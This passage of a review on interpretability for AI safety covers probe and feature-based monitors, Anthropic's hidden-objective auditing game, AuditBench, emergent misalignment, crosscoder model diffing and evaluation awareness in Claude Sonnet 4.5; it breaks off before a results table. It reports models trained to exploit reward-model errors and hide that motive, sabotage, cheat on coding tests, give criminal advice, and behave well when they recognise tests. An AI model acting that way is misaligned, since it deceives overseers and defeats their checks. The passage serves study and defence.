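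AUC alone is a poor guide for such systems because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous request but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Among a million requests, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch 100 real cases. The Anthropic researchers therefore measured performance only at false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, and gave extra weight to the lower rates.

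Developers can also pair a probe that uses little compute with a classifier that uses much more but checks only the requests the probe flags. If the probe uses 0.1 percent as much compute as the main model, the second classifier uses as much as the main model, and 5 percent of requests reach it, the two together use 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1 percent as much compute as the main model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with a linear probe as its first stage. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 percent for Anthropic's earlier system. During 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Google's team also found that combining a probe with a language model worked better than either alone, though their probes did little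 to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

The best-documented deployment of a feature classifier is at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, calls this the first known business use of sparse autoencoders as a safeguard for language models. The monitor runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model. It passes activations from a middle layer of Llama through an autoencoder with 32,768 features, and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) then classifies each token.

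For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the classifier only on synthetic messages, although it had to work on real ones. The feature classifier lost much less accuracy than the raw probes when applied to real messages. Goodfire also extensively tuned attention-based probes, which did better than the simpler raw probes but worse than the feature classifier.

This result from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, is the strongest practical result in favour of feature classifiers, but it depends on the setting. Features did better on Japanese and mixed-language text but not on English alone, and Goodfire had trained the autoencoder on both English and Japanese. The task was to label individual tokens, while most of the negative results concern whole prompts. Goodfire also suggests that using relatively few features may have helped, because larger autoencoders tend to split one concept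 across many features.

In Goodfire's comparison, a much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found as many pieces of personal data as the feature classifier when matches had to be exact, and more when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that features are more flexible. Once the autoencoder is running, another classifier adds very little overhead and doesn't affect the existing ones, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training for each new category. Raw probes share this advantage. Features also offer a way to check what a classifier relies on, but Goodfire did not publish that analysis.

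A dense probe suits a company that monitors for a known danger, because the company can describe the danger and generate examples of it. Feature classifiers remain more common in research, and developers also use features to scan transcripts for unexpected behaviour before releasing a model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies linear classifiers to features to detect, token by token, when a model is exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored.

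Features may also allow a smaller monitor. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built classifiers that label each token of a reply with one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare. For each of two small Gemma 3 models, they took 150 features from each of ten layers, so the classifier had 1,500 inputs in both cases. Classifiers on raw activations could match its accuracy only when they were several times larger. This type of autoencoder can compute each feature's activity separately, so a monitor that uses a fixed 150 features per layer can skip the rest.

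## Searching for a planted hidden objective

An audit is a search for a model's hidden or unwanted tendencies. A classifier is built to detect something a person has already named, such as a home address or a request for help with a bioweapon, but an auditor may have no idea what the tendencies are. This makes audits hard to test, because nobody can mark an auditor's answer without knowing the right one. Researchers get round this by secretly training a tendency into a model and asking other people to find it.

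Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, describes a blind game of this kind. A red team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without being told how it had been trained. Three of them found the objective. The best-performing team found it by searching through sparse autoencoder features, but it also had a sample of the model's training data, which was crucial.

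### Training a model to please its grader

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in imitation of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. The red team built an extreme case from Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They trained it on a large number of generated documents that looked like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. The documents described 52 invented errors of reward models as if they were real. One supposed error was to give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. Another, mentioned in the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), was a preference for Python variables written in camelCase.
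2. The documents alone did not make the model exploit the errors, so the red team also trained it on conversations in which the assistant exploited 47 of the 52.
3. By default, the model readily admitted that it wanted a high score. The red team therefore trained it never to give this reason, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The model also exploited the other five errors. Chocolate in omelettes and camelCase in Python are unrelated except that, according to the documents, reward models rate both highly. The red team concluded that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it had been told reward models rate highly, rather than just 47 separate habits.

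### What the four teams had

In VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Sam Marks, one of the researchers, said each team's audit took a few days' work. After some open-ended investigation, the red team told the auditing teams about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team had to explain what caused that behaviour and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors.

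| Teams | Could use features | Had training data | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | No | Yes | Yes |
| One | No | No | No |

The team that had the data but no features succeeded, so features were not necessary. The game didn't test whether features alone would have been enough, because every team with features also had the data. It is also hard to say how much the fourth team's failure proves. One reader of Anthropic's report doubted that this team was as good as professional jailbreakers at extracting secrets from a model. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the four teams.

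### From a prompt to the documents

The best-performing team's search went like this:

1. A researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors".
2. The autoencoder turned the model's activations on this text into a list of active features.
3. To find out what a feature meant, the researcher looked at the passages of training data on which it was most active.
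4. For one feature, those passages were about errors in reward models. They came from the red team's invented documents, a very small part of the data.
5. Once a team had found these documents, it could read them to get the list of errors, or ask the model for everything it knew about the errors of reward models.

One researcher, working alone, reached the documents in 90 minutes.

The features narrowed the search, but the documents contained the answer. Step 3 also requires access to the data. With a different collection of text, the same feature might have pointed to a vaguer topic, such as flaws in AI training, and would not have led to a list of 52 errors.

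Questioning the model helped at both the start and the end of the investigation. When asked to rate its own personality, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Auditors also tried prefilling, in which they wrote the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. When the reply opened with a supposedly private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes added that it should not mention reward models. These clues are much easier to interpret for someone who has already seen the documents. The secrecy training had taught the model to hide its motive, but a team that knew the right topic could still get the whole list by asking about reward models in general.

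### Would a text search have done as well?

An ordinary semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, found the documents as well as the feature search did when given the same prompt, and it did not use the audited model. The researchers tried it after noticing that the prompt and the documents were both about unintended behaviour in AI systems. They had at first been astonished that the feature search worked, because it seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding.

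Semantic search typically turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the query q with each document d:

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the first number in each list stands for AI misbehaviour and the second for cooking, an invented document about reward models and chocolate might be (0.8, 0.6), and an ordinary recipe (0, 1).

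| Query | Chocolate document | Ordinary recipe |
|---|---|---|
| AI with concerning behaviours, (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| The model's omelette recipe, (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 |

The first query finds the document easily. The second ranks every ordinary recipe above it, and a large data set may contain thousands of recipes.

Anthropic found that an auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and searches the training data for similar text will find only more recipes. But while the model wrote the recipe, some features for the errors of reward models were active, along with the expected ones for cooking. The recipe doesn't mention reward models, so this information had to come from the model. The researchers also turned the reward-model features on and off, and confirmed that these features helped cause the model to add chocolate.

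This is the best evidence in the study that features can add something to a text search. But it comes from a follow-up on eight auditing techniques, and by then the researchers knew the hidden objective. A feature for reward-model errors is much easier to spot in a list of cooking features if you already know it matters. The documents had also given the model a clear concept for the autoencoder to pick up.

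In the follow-up, the researchers also found ways to extract the secret from the model's text alone. The secrecy training applied to the assistant's side of a conversation, so they had the model write the user's side too. The imagined user sometimes asked pointed questions about the assistant's motives. One of the researchers later commented that this was only marginally effective and that having the model narrate a story about the assistant worked much better.

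Anthropic concluded that the study did not settle whether interpretability is useful for audits in practice. The study had only one planted objective and four teams, and people who know the objective cannot repeat the audit.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the search any number of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some, such as flattery, show up in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising bad ideas when the user works at Anthropic.

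Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, with 40,000 documents describing it or with 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then used two kinds of secrecy training, which brought the total to 56 models. The milder kind showed the model examples of evasive answers, and the stricter kind also penalised confessions. Before secrecy training, they got confessions on about 51 percent of test prompts from the document-trained models and 9 percent from the conversation-trained ones. In the first version of the models, the stricter training cut these rates to about 2 and 1 percent.

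The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
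| Continuing raw text, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, one at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty with a dense direction | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's text. In the batch versions, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results. The same techniques didn't help the agent when it had to write the prompts itself, and it didn't try raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

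Sparse autoencoder features gave little benefit on any type of model. The researchers also tested four other tools that use the model's internals, including the honesty steering in the table and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, all five tools together raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

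Features did help in some cases. One model was trained to be sceptical about laws to regulate AI. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 with features. Several of the active features were about AI governance and regulation, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with batches of prefilled replies or raw text.

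In other cases, the active features were relevant to the hidden objective, but the agent didn't follow up on them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for the cheating. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of such hints.

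AuditBench also tested a much narrower use of features than the auditing game did. The agent could not choose a prompt and see which features became active, as the human researcher had. It received a fixed report on 50 general prompts, which listed the 50 strongest features at each token after another model had filtered out the ones that looked like noise. It could not look up the features behind something odd in a conversation, which is the use that worked for the chocolate omelette. The agent also did not have the training data. Goodfire had made the autoencoder for the ordinary Llama model, so it may have lacked features for anything new the planting had introduced. The result is evidence against giving an agent a list of features, but it is weaker evidence about a search that starts from a suspicious answer.

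The high average for raw text continuation, a black-box tool, depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. The tool succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall average was 58.0 percent, so it must have succeeded in only about 31 percent of runs on the conversation-trained models. A model that has just learned from 40,000 documents about its own behaviour will tend to write more of them when it continues raw text.

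AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because all 56 of its models had something to find and the agent had ten guesses. A smaller test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did measure them. A person and an automated auditing agent examined five models. They identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The three sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their behavior, so they were easier to catch than the models in AuditBench.

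### Features that differ when a model conceals

Anthropic also released an open copy of the model from the auditing game, built on Llama 3.3 70B. An independent researcher used it and a public autoencoder to test whether concealment has a recognisable internal pattern. The secrecy training data contains 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that hides the objective and one that admits it. The researcher ran both answers through the model, averaged the activations over each answer, and compared the activity of 65,536 features.

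With so many features, some will differ by chance, so the researcher divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 65,536. The researcher counted 43 features that passed. One was most active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on answers that praised the question before avoiding it.

The two answers contain different words, so features that respond to polite evasion will be more active on evasive answers whether or not the model has a hidden objective. To control for this, the researcher repeated the test on the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective. For the feature that responds to praise, the difference was 0.040 in the trained model and 0.020 in the original, so half of it was there before the training. Another feature differed more in the original model than in the trained one. A third showed almost no difference in the original, which suggests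 that the training changed something.

The write-up has other weaknesses. It lists five features as passing the threshold, but one has a p-value of about 0.0000045, roughly six times the threshold. The researcher did not steer with any of the features, so there is no evidence that they cause concealment. The difference also disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation, which is unsurprising because both answers follow the same prompt and the shared text dilutes any difference. The comparison also used thousands of answers already sorted into concealing and confessing, which an auditor facing an unknown model would not have.

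### Is a planted objective easier to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises on its own. In the auditing game, the training data contained an explanation of what was wrong with the model. One reader of Anthropic's report pointed out that much of the approach might fail if a model picked up a hidden tendency during reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards instead of documents.

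One of the researchers largely agreed that the documents were plausibly quite important for every technique the teams had used. The documents may have given the model an explanation of its behaviour that it could later reveal inadvertently. When the model wrote freely from an empty prompt, 2.4 percent of the texts revealed something about the invented errors. The researcher expected that almost none would have done so if the documents had been part of the model's original training instead of a late addition.

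The objection applies to the feature search as well as the text search. The decisive feature was easy to interpret because it was most active on documents that explicitly described the objective. A model that had learned the same behaviour from rewards alone might have no such feature, or one that nobody could recognise without the documents.

Planting can leave other traces. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internals, which auditors can exploit by comparing the model before and after training. In their first set of models, a mistake in the data for the stricter secrecy training led some models to write an imaginary user's reply after their own. This happened in about 20 percent of the transcripts they checked. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, but an undetected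 fault of this kind could give an auditor a clue unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

The best argument for planting an objective is that a test needs a known answer, and researchers can vary how they plant it to see which results hold up. Planting can also make the search harder in one way, because these models were specially trained not to confess, and a model that developed a tendency by accident might not have had that training.

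In AuditBench, the agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, and in 22.2 percent on models trained on conversations and given the stricter kind. Nobody knows which of these is more like a tendency that arises by itself, but the second group was not trained on documents describing its behaviour. On that group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with plain chat, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

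## Finding what a round of training changed

An auditor with copies of a model from before and after a round of training can compare the two and look only at what changed. Researchers call this model diffing. They have used it most to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it misbehave in many other situations.

### From bad code to bank robbery

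Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

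Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, although a reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that training drew on something the model already had. Some of the reasoning models they trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

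### Ranking features by how much they changed

To find out what the training had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. Run the original and the retrained model on the same 44 prompts, average each feature's activity over the tokens, and subtract one average from the other.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
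3. Steer the original model with each of these at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
4. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, and use the highest one that leaves no more than 10 percent of the answers incoherent. Keep the ten features with the strongest effect.
5. Subtract the same features in the misaligned models to see whether the misbehaviour falls, and read the texts that activate them.

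The strongest of the ten features had the tenth-largest rise in activity. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on jailbreaks in chats, especially prompts to play a character without scruples. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with it, the model answered like a comic-book villain. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

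Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. The model is more likely to give bad advice when it plays a malicious character, so training it on bad advice would strengthen that character, including its other behaviour. They tested part of this by steering the original model with the toxic persona feature and measuring how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice.

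### The toxic persona as a warning sign

In the subjects the researchers examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This was an easy test, because they had ranked the features using nine of the same misaligned models. Mixing good and bad training data gave a more useful result. The feature's activity rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. For code, the feature was not the only early warning, because a simple test for insecure code also detected a change before the general misalignment score did.

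The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but it deceived users more often in other tests. The feature was not very active in models trained on answers written by people, even though some of those models became incoherent and gave a few harmful replies. The feature therefore detects one kind of misbehaviour but can miss others.

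Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with very little training and without using features. They took the model they had trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each step. This reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5 percent. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature remained more active than in the original GPT-4o.

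The researchers called this a relatively easy audit because, unlike the teams searching for a planted objective, they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that brought it out. To see how far they could get without those prompts, they ranked features by how much they changed on the training data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. An auditor reading the list might have noticed these features, but would still have needed a way to test which ones mattered.

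### A large change is not always a cause

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on correct answers in the same subject. These invented average activities show why that helps:

| Feature | Original model | Trained on good medical advice | Trained on bad medical advice |
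|---|---|---|---|
| medical terms | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| sarcasm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Compared with the original model, "medical terms" rose by 1.1 and "sarcasm" by only 0.3. Compared with the model trained on good advice, "medical terms" rose by 0.1, and "sarcasm" rose the most.

Vetter and colleagues took the features that changed most and used labels to pick 126 that looked relevant, such as ones about jailbreaks, manipulation or refusal. Steering with 25 of these caused coherent misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of answers misaligned, while training that model on bad advice made at most 35 percent misaligned. Steering also reduced misalignment in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, where turning up a feature for statements about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 23 to under 2 percent.

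The labels were useful for choosing features, even though four out of five of the chosen features failed. In the three models where the researchers also tried features picked at random from the same lists, the random ones caused almost no misalignment. A feature's rank by how much it had changed did not correlate with its effect when steered.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and abuse. Training on these pages did not reliably produce coherent misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into questions and answers. Misalignment did appear reliably after training on new answers that a language model wrote from the same material, but at most about 11 percent of the trained model's answers were misaligned. A text can therefore strongly activate a harmful feature even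 if training on it does not reliably make a model misbehave.

### Attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to rank features by their likely effect instead of by their change in activity. Their method needs only the misbehaving model. They give the model the same prompt many times, collect both bad and good answers, and estimate how much each feature made the bad answers more likely than the good ones.

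In principle, they could remove each feature in turn and measure the change, but with about two million features that would take far too much computation. They use the gradient instead. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the feature's direction. Let g be the gradient of the loss, which shows how the model's surprise at a given answer changes with each number in the activation. The feature's attribution for that answer is

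δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The first factor measures how much pushing the activation further along the feature's direction would help produce the answer. The second measures how far the activation exceeds its average along that direction. A feature scores highly only if both factors are large. The researchers average δ over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one.

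For example, suppose a health question activates two features:

| Feature | Amount above average | g · d, bad answer | g · d, good answer | Difference in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical terms | 5 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 |
| outrage | 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6 |

The "medical terms" feature is further above its average, but it adds equally to both answers, so its effect cancels when they are compared. Both answers follow the same prompt, so each feature is above its average by the same amount for both, and the whole difference comes from the gradients.

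Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on a model trained to give wrong health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. For each model, they compared the top 100 features by attribution with the top 100 by change in activity. The attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and its features had a larger average effect. Like other gradient-based estimates, attribution is inaccurate when a feature's effect is far from proportional to its strength, so they checked the results by steering.

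The same feature ranked first in both tests. Steering with it also had the largest effect of any feature in either list, raising misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable agreement by 40 percent. The researchers had not expected two such different faults to share a cause. The texts that most activated the feature were long political arguments, and a label based on them would probably not have worried an auditor. But steering with it made the model write aggressive and inflammatory text, and the researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

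Attribution still requires someone to recognise the bad behaviour and collect examples of it. Those examples are also enough to compute a dense direction, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared attribution only with another way of ranking features.

### Starting from a description of the trait

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) takes a top-down approach to similar traits. The user describes in words a trait such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and the method produces a dense direction for it without an autoencoder. Someone who already suspects sycophancy can therefore start at once, whereas Wang and colleagues first had to train an autoencoder on 136 billion tokens. They could then use it to study many differently trained models without naming a trait in advance.

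Dense directions can also control emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Soligo and colleagues, who computed a direction as the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made an aligned model misbehave, and removing it made many different misaligned models behave better. Nobody has compared such a direction with the best autoencoder features on the same model at the same loss of coherence, so there is no good evidence that either gives more control. Wang and colleagues wrote that autoencoders let them make progress more quickly than simpler representation engineering did, but they were describing their experience and reported no measured comparison.

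The clearest advantage of features in this work was that they separated the misbehaviour into parts that nobody had specified in advance. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm feature caused factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement instead. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, but they had to choose the kinds first, and few people would have thought to include understatement.

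A dense direction can capture a trait that has no single feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, computed persona vectors for Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with 131,072 features. The closest feature had a similarity of 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for making things up. These matches are weak, but far above the similarity of about 0.016 that two random directions typically have in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

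Each trait may be spread over several features. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the features closest to the sycophancy vector, looked up the matching directions in a different model, Qwen3-8B, and averaged them, giving closer matches more weight. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama.

### One dictionary for two models

An ordinary autoencoder trained on the earlier model can show that an existing feature has become more active, but it may have no feature for something new. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, was an early attempt to solve this. The method was to continue training the autoencoder alongside the model and see which features changed. In October 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, proposed the crosscoder, which learns a single set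 of features for the models before and after training.

A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and computes a single activity fⱼ for each feature. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

x̂ = c + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ  (first model)

x̂′ = c′ + Σⱼ fⱼ d′ⱼ  (second model)

If a feature is useful in only one model, training should shrink its direction in the other to zero length. Similar lengths in the two models suggest a shared feature, and a length of zero in the original model suggests that the later training created the feature.

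The second conclusion is often wrong. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways the training loss produces false positives. The original crosscoder's penalty, which is like an ordinary autoencoder's, adds λfⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖) to the loss for each feature.

The penalty can remove a direction that the base model (the model before chat training) uses. Suppose λ is 0.64 and a feature with an activity of 1 contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.3 to the base model's. Leaving the feature out of the chat reconstruction would add an error of 2² = 4, while including it in full adds a penalty of 0.64 × 2 = 1.28, so training keeps it. In the base model, leaving it out adds an error of only 0.3² = 0.09, while including it in full adds a penalty of 0.64 × 0.3 ≈ 0.19. Training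 therefore sets the base direction to zero, and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

The penalty also does not discourage duplicates. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1), and so do two separate features, one for each model, if they activate on the same text. The crosscoder can therefore split a concept that both models share into a "new" feature and a "lost" one.

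To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much each supposedly new direction helped explain the base model's activations. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model were false positives. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize length, and a duplicated concept takes up two of the limited places instead of one.

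Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder were genuine. Some detected false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, or different kinds of request to refuse. To test whether these features mattered, the researchers took the 3,176 that looked most specific to the chat model and split them into a more specific half and a less specific half. They added each half to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the early part of the reply, the more specific half closed 50 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6 percent. Over full replies, however, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of the difference as its features did. Researchers also cannot tell from this method whether chat training created a concept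 or only changed when an existing one becomes active.

Crosscoders can also miss a real change. Narrow training alters little of the activation, so a crosscoder usually lowers its loss more by using its features for what the two models share. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a loss term that rewards reconstructing the difference between the models, and reserved most of the features for this. They found a relevant feature in all ten narrowly trained models they tested, including several with emergent misalignment, while two earlier designs succeeded on six and four. They knew what each model had learned when they judged the features. To check for false alarms, they compared two identical copies of Llama, and no feature stood out.

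This kind of discovery did not require features either. Kassem and colleagues compared their crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, which examines the difference in activations without an autoencoder and lets an AI agent question the trained model. A language model that had not been told about the training tried to work out the training's purpose from the crosscoder's results. It scored about as well as the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens on emergent misalignment and false facts, but worse on a model that had learned a preference for cats from training on strings of numbers. The crosscoder took less work to use because it did not require further questioning of the trained model.

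### Comparing models of different design

A developer may also want to compare a new model with an unrelated one, perhaps from another company. The two models may split text into different tokens and have activations of different lengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken first matched up the corresponding stretches of text, then trained crosscoders in which some features could help reconstruct the activations of only one model. This restriction prevents those features from becoming shared between the models, as they tend to in an ordinary crosscoder.

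A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning its Party feature up made it write something close to propaganda, and turning the feature down made it answer more truthfully. Steering along the corresponding feature in the other model had almost no effect. This shows only that Llama has no closely matching direction for Party loyalty, and it may still have the concept.

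Earlier work had led the researchers to look for political features like these, but they did not expect to find a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals over copyright. When they turned it up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Turning it down stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work.

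In a simulation with known concepts, crosscoders with features reserved for one model found more of the truly exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually produced more false positives too. In the real models, most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had already noticed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features in ordinary crosscoders tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

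Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. They accept extra false alarms because an auditor can check and discard them. A single run can also miss features. Across five runs with different random starts or numbers of reserved features, the Party feature appeared every time and the American feature four times, but narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

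## Features in safety assessments before release

A developer preparing to release a model has the training data and every earlier version of the model, so it can use all the methods described so far. But unlike a researcher who has planted a fault, the developer doesn't know whether there is one to find. It publishes its results in a system card, a long report on the new model's abilities and faults. Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of using features at this stage. OpenAI's studies of GPT-4o started from known faults, and Google monitors requests to Gemini with dense probes.

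Much of Anthropic's work concerns evaluation awareness. If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, good test results may be weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tests its models with honeypots, staged situations that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model could delete company files that prove its own misconduct. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful action on any of 100 such prompts, but more than 80 percent of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to find out whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests.

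The researchers trained an autoencoder on a version of the model from partway through post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They then ranked the features by how much their average activity rose between an early version of the model and the final one. On the honeypots, a feature for fake or suspicious content rose the most. On a set of blackmail scenarios, a feature for machine-generated text and one for the Rationalist movement and AI safety took the top two places, and a feature for fictional content ranked seventh.

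For the honeypots, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. Someone still had to pick the interesting features out of the list, because the top ten for the honeypots also included features for word fragments, colons in structured data and JavaScript syntax.

To test whether the interesting features affected behaviour, the researchers subtracted their directions at every token. They tried 14 directions, plus ten random features as a control:

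| Source of the direction | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features that became more active during training | 4 | Fake or suspicious content |
| Features found in other ways | 6 | Living in a simulation or dream |
| Dense directions, each from one pair of prompts | 4 | "a fictional scenario" minus "a real scenario" |
| Random features (control) | 10 | – |

On the honeypots, subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often, and subtracting some of them made it misbehave. The "highest rate" below is for the direction with the largest effect:

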